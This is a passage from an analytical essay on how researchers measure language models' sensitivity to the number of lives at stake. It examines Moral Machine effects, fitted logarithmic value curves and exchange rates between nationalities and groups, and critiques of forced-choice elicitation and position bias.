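None of this isolates how a model responds to the number of lives. Suppose the number of lives has an effect of 0.5 on people's choices, and two models match people on the other eight factors. One model ignores the number, so its effect is 0, and the other always saves the larger group, so its effect is 1. Both are at a distance of 0.5 from people. A third model could match people exactly on number and be just as far from them because it ignores age.

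In the 2024 comparison, most of the GPT-4o and o1 models had number effects close to the human one but an overall distance from people of 0.9 to 1.0. The smaller o1-mini had a larger number effect than people did, choosing the larger group almost every time, but its distance was only 0.7 because it was closer to people on other factors. A falling distance therefore can't show whether larger models give more weight to numbers, or even whether they choose the larger group more often. Answering those questions requires looking at the effect of number by itself.

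Studies in several languages have a similar difficulty, because a change in overall agreement with human preferences may come from gender or age while the preference for larger groups stays the same. The number effect again has to be compared separately. Jin and colleagues tested 19 models on Moral Machine dilemmas in more than 100 languages. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) summarise the outcome in *Pull or Not to Pull?* as drifting agreement with human preferences and inconsistent answers, and warn that translation errors may be partly responsible. Vida, Damken and Lauscher also found that a model's moral biases vary with the language of the prompt. Among people, language does not seem to explain the differences between countries, since Awad and colleagues found the same clusters of countries when they included only visitors who had relied on the pictures.

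### One against two and one against five

Smaller sets of dilemmas can measure more directly whether a model chooses the larger group. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* uses 640 car dilemmas, some with groups of equal size and others with one person against two or five. The people also differ in age, gender, fitness or social status, so a model may have to choose between one doctor and five criminals.

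The study's score is the share of the possible extra lives that a model saves. Suppose a model faces one dilemma with one person against two and another with one person against five. Choosing the larger group saves one extra life in the first and four in the second, for a total of five. A model that saves the five but not the pair scores 4/5, and one that does the opposite scores 1/5, so the score gives more weight to the dilemma with more lives at stake. But a model that picks the larger group 80% of the time in both kinds also scores 4/5, so we can't tell from the score whether a model responds more strongly to five than to two.

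Models scored 0.64 on average when they had to decide before explaining, and 0.79 when they reasoned first. If a model picks the larger group equally often in both kinds of dilemma, these scores correspond to number effects of about 0.28 and 0.58. Even after reasoning, the average was lower in dilemmas about social status (0.77) than in those about gender (0.82). This fits the study's suggestion that associations with particular kinds of people make models less likely to choose the larger group, though the study did not test this separately.

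Models trained specifically to reason did better still:

| Standard model | Score | Reasoning counterpart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.77 | QwQ 32B | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B A3B | 0.92 | Same model, reasoning mode on | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.94 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 |
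| Qwen 3 32B | 0.95 | Same model, reasoning mode on | 1.00 |

All six pairs changed in the same direction. The standard models also wrote out their reasoning before deciding, as the prompt instructed, so the comparison is between two kinds of reasoning. Two pairs are the cleanest comparisons because each ran the same Qwen 3 model with its reasoning mode off and on. They gained only 0.02 and 0.05, but they had little room to improve. The larger gains come from pairs that also differ in training.

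Scores also rose after direct preference optimization, often the last step in training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to produce the kind people prefer. This happened in all four models that the study compared before and after the step. Tülu 3 70B, for example, went from 0.80 to 0.88. This training data may therefore contain a preference for saving more lives, though the comparison does not identify which examples are responsible.

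Models that more often mentioned the number of lives in the reasons they wrote before deciding also saved the larger group more often. So did models that more often mentioned the equal worth of everyone involved. Parfit also linked equal worth to saving the larger group in his reply to Taurek. The study found only a correlation across models, so the reasons may not have caused the choices.

### Five against four

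A choice between five people and four is a harder test of whether the size of the difference matters. Ding and colleagues took 27 dilemmas from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game in which players decide whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. In the first dilemma, the trolley is heading for five people, and pulling the lever kills one person instead. In the second, pulling the lever kills four people instead of five.

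| People on the side track | Lives saved on balance | Players who pull the lever | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 73% | 15.3 million |
| 4 | 1 | 68% | 14.6 million |

The share of players who pull the lever falls by only five percentage points when the net number of lives saved falls by three-quarters. Every language model in the comparison pulled the lever in both cases.

The players' answers look like scope insensitivity, but two firm rules would produce almost the same result. If every player either always minimised deaths or always refused to kill, the first group would pull the lever in both dilemmas and the second in neither. The share pulling it would then stay the same, however much the minimisers valued each extra life. Players also see the second dilemma immediately after the first, so they may simply repeat their answer. The five-point drop does suggest that the margin matters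 to some people.

The models' unanimity is even harder to interpret because Ding and colleagues collected one yes-or-no answer from each model for each dilemma and ethical framing, with no neutral option. A weak preference for four deaths over five would look the same as a firm one.

### Why a high effect does not reveal the curve

Under any value function that rises with the number of lives, the larger group is worth more. A chooser who always takes the option they value more therefore has a number effect of exactly 1.0, even if their value function is nearly flat. With v(n) = n^0.01, for example, five lives are worth only 1.016 times as much as one.

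A high AMCE therefore shows that a model prefers more lives to fewer and acts on this preference in nearly every case, but not how much more it values the larger group. An effect below 1 doesn't show this either, because random variation in the answers, competing features such as age, and the shape of the curve can all lower the effect. Separating random variation from the shape of the curve requires choices between many different pairs of numbers.

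These tests are also limited by their small group sizes. A model that valued each additional life equally up to five, and gave no weight to any beyond that, would answer every dilemma in them the same way as a model that valued lives in proportion to their number. Yet the first model would be indifferent between saving ten people and saving ten thousand.

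## Fitting a value curve to choices between numbers of lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used many choices between numbers of lives to fit a separate value curve for people from each of several countries. From these curves, they concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. That ratio depends on how steeply the curves rise as well as on how the model ranks the two countries.

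### Collecting the choices

Each option is a short statement about the world, such as that a certain number of people from a certain country are saved. The researchers use a forced-choice prompt to ask the model, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They ask about each pair ten times in each order at temperature 1, which gives 20 answers per pair.

The researchers ask each question in both orders because models often give the same letter regardless of order when the options are close in value. GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". *Utility Engineering* treats this as a way of expressing indifference when the format allows no neutral answer. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted values better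 at predicting choices that weren't used in the fitting. With lives, though, averaging could hide a slight preference for saving 11 people over 10.

The main experiments in *Utility Engineering* use 500 outcomes of many kinds, which form 124,750 pairs. Asking about every pair would take a lot of computation, so the paper fits its model to 8,965 of them. A program starts with a random selection, computes provisional values, and then picks more pairs of outcomes that have similar values and that it has rarely compared. This is sensible because a choice between 100 and 150 lives may reveal more than a choice between one life and 1,000, which has a predictable answer.

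### From choice probabilities to a scale

A random utility model assumes that an option's worth varies a little each time the model considers it. In the version that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues use, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the worth of option x follows a bell curve with average μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The model picks whichever option is worth more at that moment. If the two variations are independent, the probability of choosing x over y is

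P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both standard deviations are 1, a difference of 1 between the averages means that the model picks the better option 76% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 92%. A computer adjusts the averages and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

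This scale has no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every μ changes none of the predictions, so researchers usually set the average of all the options to zero. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models. For DeepSeek V3.2, the fitted value is −2.57 for saving one Christian and +2.49 for saving 1,000. The negative number only means that saving one Christian has a lower value than the average option in the set. Because the zero is arbitrary, we can't divide one value by the other to find out how many times better it is to save 1,000 people.

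The unit is arbitrary too, since multiplying every μ and every σ by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so values from separate sets of options are not comparable. For the model MiMo V2.5 Pro, the fitted value of saving 60 humans is 0.52 higher than that of saving one when the other options are mostly animals. When all the options are people from different countries, the value for 60 people from DR Congo is 3.17 higher than for one person from Russia. The larger second gap does not by itself show a stronger response to number, because the units may differ and nationality may explain part of the gap.

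The fitted values predict new choices well. *Utility Engineering* reports 92.0% accuracy for GPT-4o on the 500 mixed outcomes, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. Zhou and Ackerman averaged 94.4% across 28 combinations of model and topic, but they also found that models did not write better when promised that good work would fund an outcome they ranked highly. Accuracy measures only whether the fit predicts the more popular option in each pair. It is good evidence that a model's choices follow a consistent order, but weak evidence about the distances between options, which determine the shape of a value curve.

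### The logarithmic curve

The next step uses only the fitted averages. For each group of people X, *Utility Engineering* draws the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

through the values for different numbers of lives N, with a separate a and b for each group. Because ln 1 = 0, b is the value of saving one person from the group. The slope, a, says how strongly the value responds to number.

On this curve, every doubling of the number of lives adds the same value, a × ln 2, or about 0.69a. Going from one life to two therefore adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The 1,001st life adds about a/1,000, roughly 1/700 of what the second life adds. Taken literally as a measure of worth, the curve shows extreme diminishing sensitivity and is flatter at large numbers than any of the power curves described earlier.

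In a chart in the appendix of *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's values lie very close to the fitted curves, but the chart covers amounts of wellbeing for particular individuals, not numbers of lives. The paper drops any group whose mean squared error exceeds 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 on a scale from roughly −3 to 3.

Dropping poor fits is reasonable when the aim is to compute exchange rates, but we then can't tell from the remaining groups how often the logarithmic form fails. The threshold also lets very flat curves through. Suppose a model's values for one group rise by only 0.4 between one life and 1,000. Even a horizontal line through the middle would miss each value by at most 0.2, so the mean squared error would be at most 0.04 and the group would pass whatever the true shape of its curve. Flat curves also produce the most extreme exchange rates.

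The newer models also almost always value more lives above fewer. Zhou and Ackerman compared the number saved with the fitted value for each religion, country and animal species, and found an average rank correlation of 0.9998, where 1 means that the value always rises with the number. Any increasing curve would produce a correlation of 1, so this result doesn't favour the logarithm over other increasing curves.

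Some of their values don't look logarithmic. Qwen3.6 Plus assigns −2.49 to saving one cockroach, −2.13 to saving two and −1.94 to saving 60. On a logarithmic curve, the step from one to two would make up 17% of the rise from one to 60, but here it makes up 65%. Three values from one model, for a species near the bottom of its ranking, are weak evidence about how models value human lives, but they show that the method can produce other shapes.

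### Deriving an exchange rate

The exchange rate between two groups is the number of lives in one group that the fitted model treats as worth one life in the other. Suppose both groups have the same slope a. One life in group 1 is worth b₁, and N lives in group 2 are worth a ln N + b₂. Setting these equal gives

b₁ = a ln N + b₂, so ln N = (b₁ − b₂)/a, and N = exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a].

The exchange rate depends strongly on the slope a, because a is in the denominator of the exponent. If the gap b₁ − b₂ is 0.7 and a = 1, the rate is e^0.7, or 2.0 lives to one. With the same gap and a = 0.3, the rate is e^2.33, or 10.3 to one. The second model's rate is higher because it responds less to number, so it takes many more people in group 2 to make up the same gap. Its preference between equally large groups is no stronger, since with all standard deviations equal to 1, both models would choose group 1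 about 69% of the time.

The same calculation can start from a rate of ten to one, the figure for GPT-4o. Very different patterns of choice would produce it, again with standard deviations of 1:

| Slope a | Gap needed for a rate of 10 to 1 | How often the model chooses the favoured group at equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 56% |

The rate in the last row comes from a model whose choices depend very little on either the group or the number of people. As the slope approaches zero, even a slight preference between groups produces an exchange rate that grows without limit. A large rate can therefore mean that a model values people very unequally, or that it hardly responds to their number. Reporting the slope and the choice probability at equal numbers alongside the rate would let readers tell these cases apart.

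When the slope is steeper, a similar gap in value implies an exchange rate closer to one-to-one. In Zhou and Ackerman's results, DeepSeek V3.2 values one Hindu life 0.30 lower than one Christian life. Its value for Christian lives rises by 5.06 between one life and 1,000, so if the curve is logarithmic, its slope is 5.06/ln 1,000, or 0.73. If the slope for Hindu lives is the same, about 1.5 Hindu lives are worth one Christian life to the model.

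If the slopes differ, no single exchange rate exists. N₁ lives in group 1 are then worth N₂ lives in group 2 when

N₂ = exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a₂] × N₁^(a₁/a₂).

With a gap of 0.7 again, and a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.5, one life in group 1 is worth 4.1 lives in group 2. The rate falls to 1.6 to one for 100 lives in group 1 and to 0.64 to one for 10,000, where the model favours group 2. The curves cross at about 1,100 lives. The rate also depends on which group the conversion starts from. If it starts from one life in group 2, a life in group 1 is worth 5.8 lives in group 2, not 4.1. *Utility Engineering* combines the conversions in both directions so that the rates are reciprocal. This simplifies the chart but hides any change in the rate as the numbers grow.

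The chart of GPT-4o's rates uses Japan as the reference country. Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil and China rank above it, and Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States rank below it. *Utility Engineering* also reports that the model would trade roughly ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. Whether these rates reflect stable preferences is disputed.

A later project, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, ranks countries without using numbers of lives. It asks 2026 models questions such as which of two countries they would rather see gain influence, and converts the answers into ratings like those of chess players. A 400-point lead means the model is expected to choose the higher-rated country ten times for every time it chooses the other. This doesn't mean the model values one citizen of that country as much as ten of the other, and the ratings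 can't be converted into such a ratio because the questions don't include numbers of lives.

### Noise or diminishing worth?

As in the self-driving car dilemmas, if a model always chooses the larger number, its choices show only how it ranks the numbers, and n, √n and ln n all fit that ranking equally well. The distances on a random utility scale therefore come entirely from inconsistent answers. The more consistently the model chooses the larger of two numbers of lives, the farther apart they are on the scale.

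The scale thus measures how reliably a model tells two options apart, which psychologists call discriminability. A gold trader who judges lumps by hand may tell 100 grams from 120 about as reliably as 1,000 grams from 1,200. A random utility model that assumes the same noise for every lump would fit a logarithmic curve to the trader's judgments of which lump is heavier, even though the trader would still pay ten times as much for ten times as much gold.

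The same can happen with lives. Suppose one chooser values lives in exact proportion to their number, but with noise whose standard deviation is 20% of that number. The probability of choosing m lives over n is then

Φ( (m − n) / [0.2 × √(m² + n²)] ),

which depends only on the ratio of m to n. A second chooser has the value function 5 ln n and a constant standard deviation of 1, so the probability is Φ( 5 ln(m/n) / √2 ), which also depends only on the ratio.

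| Ratio of larger to smaller number | Proportional value, growing noise | Logarithmic value, constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 63% | 63% |
| 1.2 | 74% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% |

The two choosers' results always differ by less than one percentage point. With 20 answers per pair, chance typically moves a result near 92% by about six points. One chooser values the thousandth life as much as the first and the other gives it almost no value, but an experimenter would need thousands of answers per pair to tell them apart.

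An assumption about the noise can determine whether the fitted value curve is logarithmic. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the elicitation method for another purpose and fixes σ at 1 for every option. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies this equal-noise case as the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model. Fitting that model to the first chooser in the table would produce a logarithmic value function, because a constant σ leaves no other way to explain why large numbers are harder to tell apart. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues let σ vary between options, so their model could in principle represent either chooser. But they fit the logarithm only to the averages, and with so few answers per pair, it is hard to separate the averages from the noise.

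Choices can also be noisy for reasons other than uncertainty about worth. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* points out that the combined probabilities from a mixture of different choosers need not fit any single model of this kind. For example, a language model might pick the larger number on 90% of runs and answer at random on the rest. It would then choose the larger number 95% of the time, whether the choice is between one life and two or between one and 1,000. A random utility model would infer about the same difference in value for both pairs, although the difference between one life and 1,000 should include the difference between one and two.

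Asking the questions at temperature 0, as Zhou and Ackerman did, removes the randomness but doesn't solve the problem. If a model always chooses the larger number, any increasing values will fit its choices, provided they are far enough apart. For example, if the experimenter tests 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives and the fitting program happens to space the four values evenly, the result is a perfect logarithmic curve produced by the test numbers and the program's defaults.

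Exchange rates are better supported than curves because they can be measured without assumptions about noise or curvature. An experimenter can offer one Japanese life against a growing number of American lives and note where the model switches. If GPT-4o switches at about ten, that trade-off describes its choices in that format even if the logarithmic curve is wrong. But the switching point alone doesn't show whether the model switches so late because it values the groups unequally or because it responds only weakly to the number.

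### Telling the curves apart

The logarithm is a limiting case of the power curves n^α. The expression (n^α − 1)/α, which is n^α shifted and rescaled, approaches ln n as α approaches zero. At α = 0.01, it gives 7.15 for 1,000 lives, while the logarithm gives 6.91. No realistic experiment could distinguish the two curves for numbers up to 1,000. Larger exponents are easier to distinguish from the logarithm, and the table shows three ways to do it.

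| Value function | Value added from 1,000 to 2,000 lives, relative to 1 to 2 | Lives that match 1,000 lives plus a fixed extra benefit | Larger prize needed in an even gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times as much | 1,010 | 199 |
| n^0.5 | 32 times as much | 1,085 | 361 |
| n^0.32 | 9 times as much | 1,189 | 596 |
| ln n | the same | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Existing data could provide only the first comparison. If the noise is constant, a model with a power curve should choose 2,000 lives over 1,000 more reliably than two over one, while a model with a logarithmic curve should be equally reliable in both. But the gold trader example shows why the noise may not be constant.

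The second comparison avoids noise by adding another good to the options. Suppose a model is indifferent between saving 20 people and saving 10 people plus providing eye operations that restore some other people's sight. The experimenter then adds the same operations to a rescue of 1,000 people and asks how many lives saved would be just as good. If value is proportional to the number of lives saved, the operations are worth ten lives and the answer is 1,010. If value is logarithmic, the operations are worth as much as doubling the number of lives saved, and the answer is 2,000. This works as long as the value of restoring sight does not depend on how many other people are saved.

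The third introduces risk. A model chooses between saving 100 people for certain and a gamble with an even chance of saving either one person or some larger number. The last column gives the larger number at which the two options are equally good, if the model takes the probabilities at face value. This number ranges from 199 for a straight line to 10,000 for a logarithm, so even a noisy experiment could distinguish the two curves. The gamble has to save at least one person because ln 0 is minus infinity. Taken literally, a logarithmic curve would make any gamble with a chance of saving nobody worse than every sure rescue. That is not a sensible way to choose, so the curve can only be an approximation over the range of numbers tested. *Utility Engineering* includes lotteries, but its worked example is about dollars.

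### Do language models store numbers on a logarithmic scale?

One possible cause of logarithmic value curves is how language models represent numbers, rather than any moral judgment. When a model processes a number, each layer of the network represents it as a list of numbers called a hidden state. If the hidden states for 1,000 and 2,000 are no further apart than those for one and two, later layers may treat the two differences as similar.

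AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested this with numbers close to successive powers of ten. They projected the models' hidden states onto a single line and measured the factor by which the gap between neighbouring powers changes at each step. That factor is 10 on an evenly spaced number line and 1 on a logarithmic one, where all the gaps are equal. Along the direction in which the hidden states varied most, the factors for six models ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, all close to logarithmic or more compressed, though Llama 3.1 8B did not place the numbers in good order. The researchers found much less compression when they instead used the direction that best tracks the numbers themselves, so the measured spacing depends partly on the method.

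*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compares the distances between whole hidden states, which avoids having to choose a direction. The study used 26 numbers from one to 1,000 and three models with seven to eight billion parameters. In every layer of the main analysis, logarithmic spacing explained the distances better than even spacing. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, logarithmic spacing accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing. A fitted power curve had an exponent of about 0.01, which makes it practically logarithmic.

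Cacioli also suggests how this fits with earlier work that found linear encoding. A short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight, so a simple linear predictor can recover numbers from the hidden states even if the spacing as a whole is compressed. Recovering numbers in one form therefore doesn't prove that the network uses that form. The same caution applies to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), because it trains its linear predictors to recover the logarithm of each number.

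The compression probably comes from the training text. Cacioli found that small numbers are far more common than large ones in 500,000 web documents, with frequency falling roughly as n^−0.77. The most efficient way to represent such numbers is to space the small ones further apart. The version of Llama without instruction training had the same spacing, which suggests that the compression arises before anyone trains the model to give helpful or ethical answers.

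The link between spacing and behaviour is much weaker. When Cacioli asked models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama's accuracy rose with the ratio between them, from 75% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89% at a ratio of 3. It needed an estimated difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart, similar to people, although the uncertainty range was 4% to 36%. Mistral 7B had the same logarithmic spacing, but its accuracy followed the absolute difference between the quantities instead of the ratio.

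Changing the hidden states directly also gave mixed results. In an early layer of Llama, shifting them along the direction that encodes size changed the answers about four times as much as shifting them in random directions. In a later layer, where the logarithmic spacing was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. At least for this kind of intervention, the comparison therefore depended more visibly on the early layer's representation of size than on the more logarithmic one in the later layer.

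Prompts about rescues usually give the number of lives in digits, and Llama compared numbers written in digits correctly 99.9% of the time. A model this accurate is unlikely to waver between saving 1,000 people and saving 2,000 because it confuses the numbers. Compression could still affect the model's later judgment of how much better the larger rescue is. Researchers could test this by applying Cacioli's intervention while a model chooses between rescues in two countries. If stretching the internal number scale lowered the exchange rate between lives in the two countries, part of the apparent inequality would come from how the model represents numbers.

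## Whether the fitted values are stable preferences

GPT-4o's rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life comes from one kind of question in one format. Critics of *Utility Engineering* have argued that the question is really about news, that the format creates preferences the model doesn't have, and that the fitted values contain obvious errors. The fitted curve is U(N) = a ln N + b, and changing the question can alter a country's level b, its slope a, or both. The exchange rate depends on both, so it can change a lot even if the slope, which measures how the model responds to the number of lives, stays the same.

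### Lives, or news about lives

The prompt presents the options as observations about the world and doesn't ask the model whom it would save. In an online exchange with Mazeika, a critic pointed out that preferring one piece of news to another is not the same as valuing one person above another. In the critic's example, news that doctors in the United States saved a malaria patient also suggests that there may be an outbreak, while the same news from Nigeria doesn't, because malaria is common there. Someone who values the two patients equally could still prefer the news from Nigeria.

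A short calculation shows what this would do to the fitted curve. Suppose bad news cancels a fixed share of the good, so that hearing of N rescues in a country is worth only as much as cN rescues with no bad news attached. The value is then

a ln(cN) + b = a ln N + (b + a ln c).

The slope stays the same and only the level falls. The exchange rate against a country where c = 1 is 1/c, so a rate of ten to one would require the bad news to cancel nine-tenths of the good news.

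That is hard to believe of the actual prompts, which mention terminal illness, not malaria. Mazeika replied that people die of terminal illness all over the world, so the news implies little else about a country. A model might still assume that American patients have good hospitals and would probably have survived anyway. To check this, the researchers added the words "who would otherwise die" to the prompts, and Mazeika said the fitted values hardly changed.

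The critic replied that the released code seemed to produce the published chart from the version without those words. The critic had also run a prompt explicitly stating that only one of the two rescues could happen, and the gaps between countries became much smaller. Mazeika thought the added words already implied that only one could happen. But if a model simply valued Americans less, stating this explicitly should make little difference, so the result is a good reason to doubt the size of the published rates.

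Newer models' rankings don't show which reading is right. Among the seven models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, the highest-ranked rescues by country were mostly of 60 people from places such as DR Congo, Ethiopia and Yemen, and the lowest were of one person from countries such as Norway, Germany, Saudi Arabia or Russia. This ranking could come from an assumption that patients in rich countries would recover anyway, or from giving priority to people who have less. Russia is among the bottom three for five of the models, which suggests that opinions about a government may also affect how models value its citizens.

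### Offering a neutral answer

Forcing a choice may create a ranking where the model has none. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries from the exchange-rate chart. They tested every pair in both orders and ran three trials. When the five-point answer scale had "No preference" as its midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time, so every country scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the midpoint, some countries scored higher than others, as in *Utility Engineering*.

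Part of the difference comes from the scale. With four points, a single answer can only score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even the slightest lean towards one country puts the score a sixth of the scale away from the midpoint. Position bias can't explain the ranking, because a lean towards whichever country comes first would cancel out when the order is reversed. GPT-4o did lean towards particular countries, but the scores may exaggerate how strongly.

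Khan and colleagues conclude that the model largely constructs its answers in response to the format. Another explanation is that training taught GPT-4o to say that all lives count equally, and the neutral option lets it say so without changing what it does when it has to choose. *Utility Engineering* notes that the model may deny any preference between countries if asked directly. Both explanations fit the data. A hospital system's situation is closer to the five-point scale if it can report a tie, and to the forced choice if it has only one ambulance to send.

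These scores compare countries, so they don't show what GPT-4o would do with a neutral option and unequal numbers. A useful test would be a choice between saving one Japanese life and ten American lives. If the fitted rate is right, GPT-4o should be nearly indifferent, whereas a model that counts lives equally would save the ten. Choosing "No preference" even between one life and 1,000 from the same country would suggest scope insensitivity.

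### When a model keeps giving the same letter

*Utility Engineering* defends forced choice by treating a model's choice of the same letter in both orders of the options as a sign of indifference, as when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between nationalities, averaging the two orders should have made their fitted values equal, but the values differed.

This is a reasonable defence, but repeating a letter doesn't always mean indifference. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, including conflicts at work. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 with the options in one order and 20 with them reversed. In one dilemma Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so it chose each option exactly 50% of the time. The researchers call a model position-locked on a dilemma if its most frequent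 letter is the same in both orders.

A model that picked letters at random would still be locked on about 34% of the dilemmas. Each set of 20 answers has about an 18% chance of splitting evenly, which doesn't count. When neither set splits evenly, the two majority letters agree half the time, so the probability of a lock is (1 − 0.176)²/2. Opus was locked on 61% of the dilemmas. That fell to 39% when Won and colleagues connected to the model directly instead of through Anthropic's command-line program, and to 22% when they also turned on reasoning.

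The models' choices became firmer as the locks disappeared. An index that runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimous answers rose from 0.34 to 0.66 with the direct connection and was 0.64 with reasoning. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was at first locked on every dilemma, it rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Won and colleagues argue only that the earlier 50% readings could not show neutrality, and they don't treat the later answers as the models' true values.

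None of those dilemmas varied the number of lives, but position bias can distort an exchange rate too. Suppose a model's slope is 1 and it values one country 0.7 above another, which makes the rate 2 to 1. If it answers "A" on half of all runs regardless of content, the fitted gap falls to 0.34 and the slope to 0.37, assuming that all standard deviations equal 1 and the slope is estimated from choices between one life and ten. The fitted rate is then e^(0.34/0.37), or about 2.5 to 1, although the model still switches countries at two lives to one.

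If the model defaults to "A" only in close comparisons, the error goes the other way. Its weak preference between countries averages out to 50% while its strong preference for large numbers remains, so the fitted rate moves towards one to one. *Utility Engineering* reports this second pattern in the most capable models, so position bias is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's large rates. The best check would be to raise the number of lives on one side until GPT-4o's answers follow the content instead of the letter, as they did with the car when the sum of money changed.

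### Letting the model reason first

In the same online discussion, Mazeika said that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models wrote out their reasoning first. Mazeika gave no figures there, but compared the answers with and without reasoning to people's deliberate and quick judgments. The difference matters because a model that actually decides who gets help might reason first, though a system that has to answer at once might not.

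Even with a figure, a rate closer to one could have two causes. A slope of 0.3 and a gap of 0.69 give a rate of ten to one. Reasoning could bring this down to two to one by shrinking the gap to 0.21, so that the model treats the countries more equally with no change in its scope sensitivity. It could also produce the same rate by leaving the gap alone and raising the slope to 1, which would increase scope sensitivity because the model would respond more to the number of people.

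Reasoning can also change a model's answers in ways unrelated to fairness. When Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters, asking for reasons before the rating clearly shifted the results on three of six cultural dimensions, such as whether a letter stressed the long or the short term. Cover letters are far from life-and-death choices, but the result suggests that a reasoned answer may not be the same preference with less noise.

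### Fitted values in the wrong order

When the critic reran the original experiments, some fitted values were in an absurd order, such as $600,000 above $800,000. The model had probably never compared those two sums. The program infers their order from comparisons with other outcomes, and one error can cause others. If it wrongly ranks $10 above $10,000, it also overestimates any outcome the model preferred to $10 but never compared with $10,000.

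Mazeika replied that such swaps are expected when the answers are noisy and the values are fitted to only some of the pairs. When the researchers tested every pair, the sums of money were often in the right order. The values from the smaller sample still correlated at more than 0.9 with those from the full set. In the experiment on lives, nearly all the sums of money ranked below every rescue, so swapping two sums would matter little.

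One remedy is to impose the rule that more is better. The critic suggested first checking a few pairs that differ only in amount and, if the model always preferred the larger amount, filling in the rest without asking. For four numbers of lives in one country, this supplies six comparisons without querying the model. But it also assumes part of what a study of scope sensitivity is meant to find out. A model that valued three million victims less than a single victim, as people's donations sometimes suggest they do, would still be fitted with a rising curve.

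How the rule enters the calculation also affects the fitted values. Recording that the model picks two lives over one 100% of the time, and 1,000 over one 100% of the time, makes the fitting program treat both differences as very large. It then moves the fitted values further apart, which raises the slope and brings the exchange rates closer to one. It is safer to require only that the value for 1,000 lives be no lower than the value for 100, and let the observed choices determine the distance.

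The rule may not be needed for lives. Zhou and Ackerman didn't impose it, yet their fitted values almost always rose with the number of lives saved. They typically asked each model about 9,100 questions per topic, covering 136 to 168 outcomes, which is much denser coverage than the earlier 8,965 pairs for 500 outcomes. At least some of the earlier disorder therefore probably came from the sampling and not from the models.

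### Newer models and different labels

A rerun in October 2025 applied a similar method to newer models, comparing people by race, sex, religion and immigration status, and again found large exchange rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people from terminal illness about an eighth as much as saving Black people. GPT-5 valued all races almost equally except white people, whom it valued about a twentieth as much as the others. Grok 4 Fast was the only model that valued people roughly equally across both race and sex.

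The rerun's author suspected that xAI, Grok's developer, had deliberately trained it to have rates close to one, but a steep slope would also produce such rates. A flat slope could likewise explain GPT-5's rate of twenty to one. With a slope of 0.1 and standard deviations of 1, GPT-5 would choose the group it favors only 58% of the time when the numbers are equal.

In the rerun, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other category in its set and "illegal aliens" second lowest, although the two labels cover largely the same people. A preference about whom to save should not reverse when the label changes, so at least in this case the fitted values reflect the tone of the words, or the politics associated with them, more than the people they describe.

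The Center for AI Safety's 2026 dashboard measures trust and welcome influence without using numbers of lives, so it has no slope to compare with these rates. It also drops refusals instead of counting them as ties, which makes the neutral-option problem harder to see. If a model declined nine out of every ten comparisons, its ranking would be based only on the ones it answered.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank highly?

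A model's ranking of outcomes might be consistent but have no influence on anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in June 2026 by asking seven models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told each model about a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. The outcomes included saving 1, 60 or 1,000 people from terminal illness. Three other models, which weren't told what the sponsor had promised, then compared the two pieces.

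| What differed between the two prompts | Piece the figure refers to | Share of decided comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well, or none | With urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

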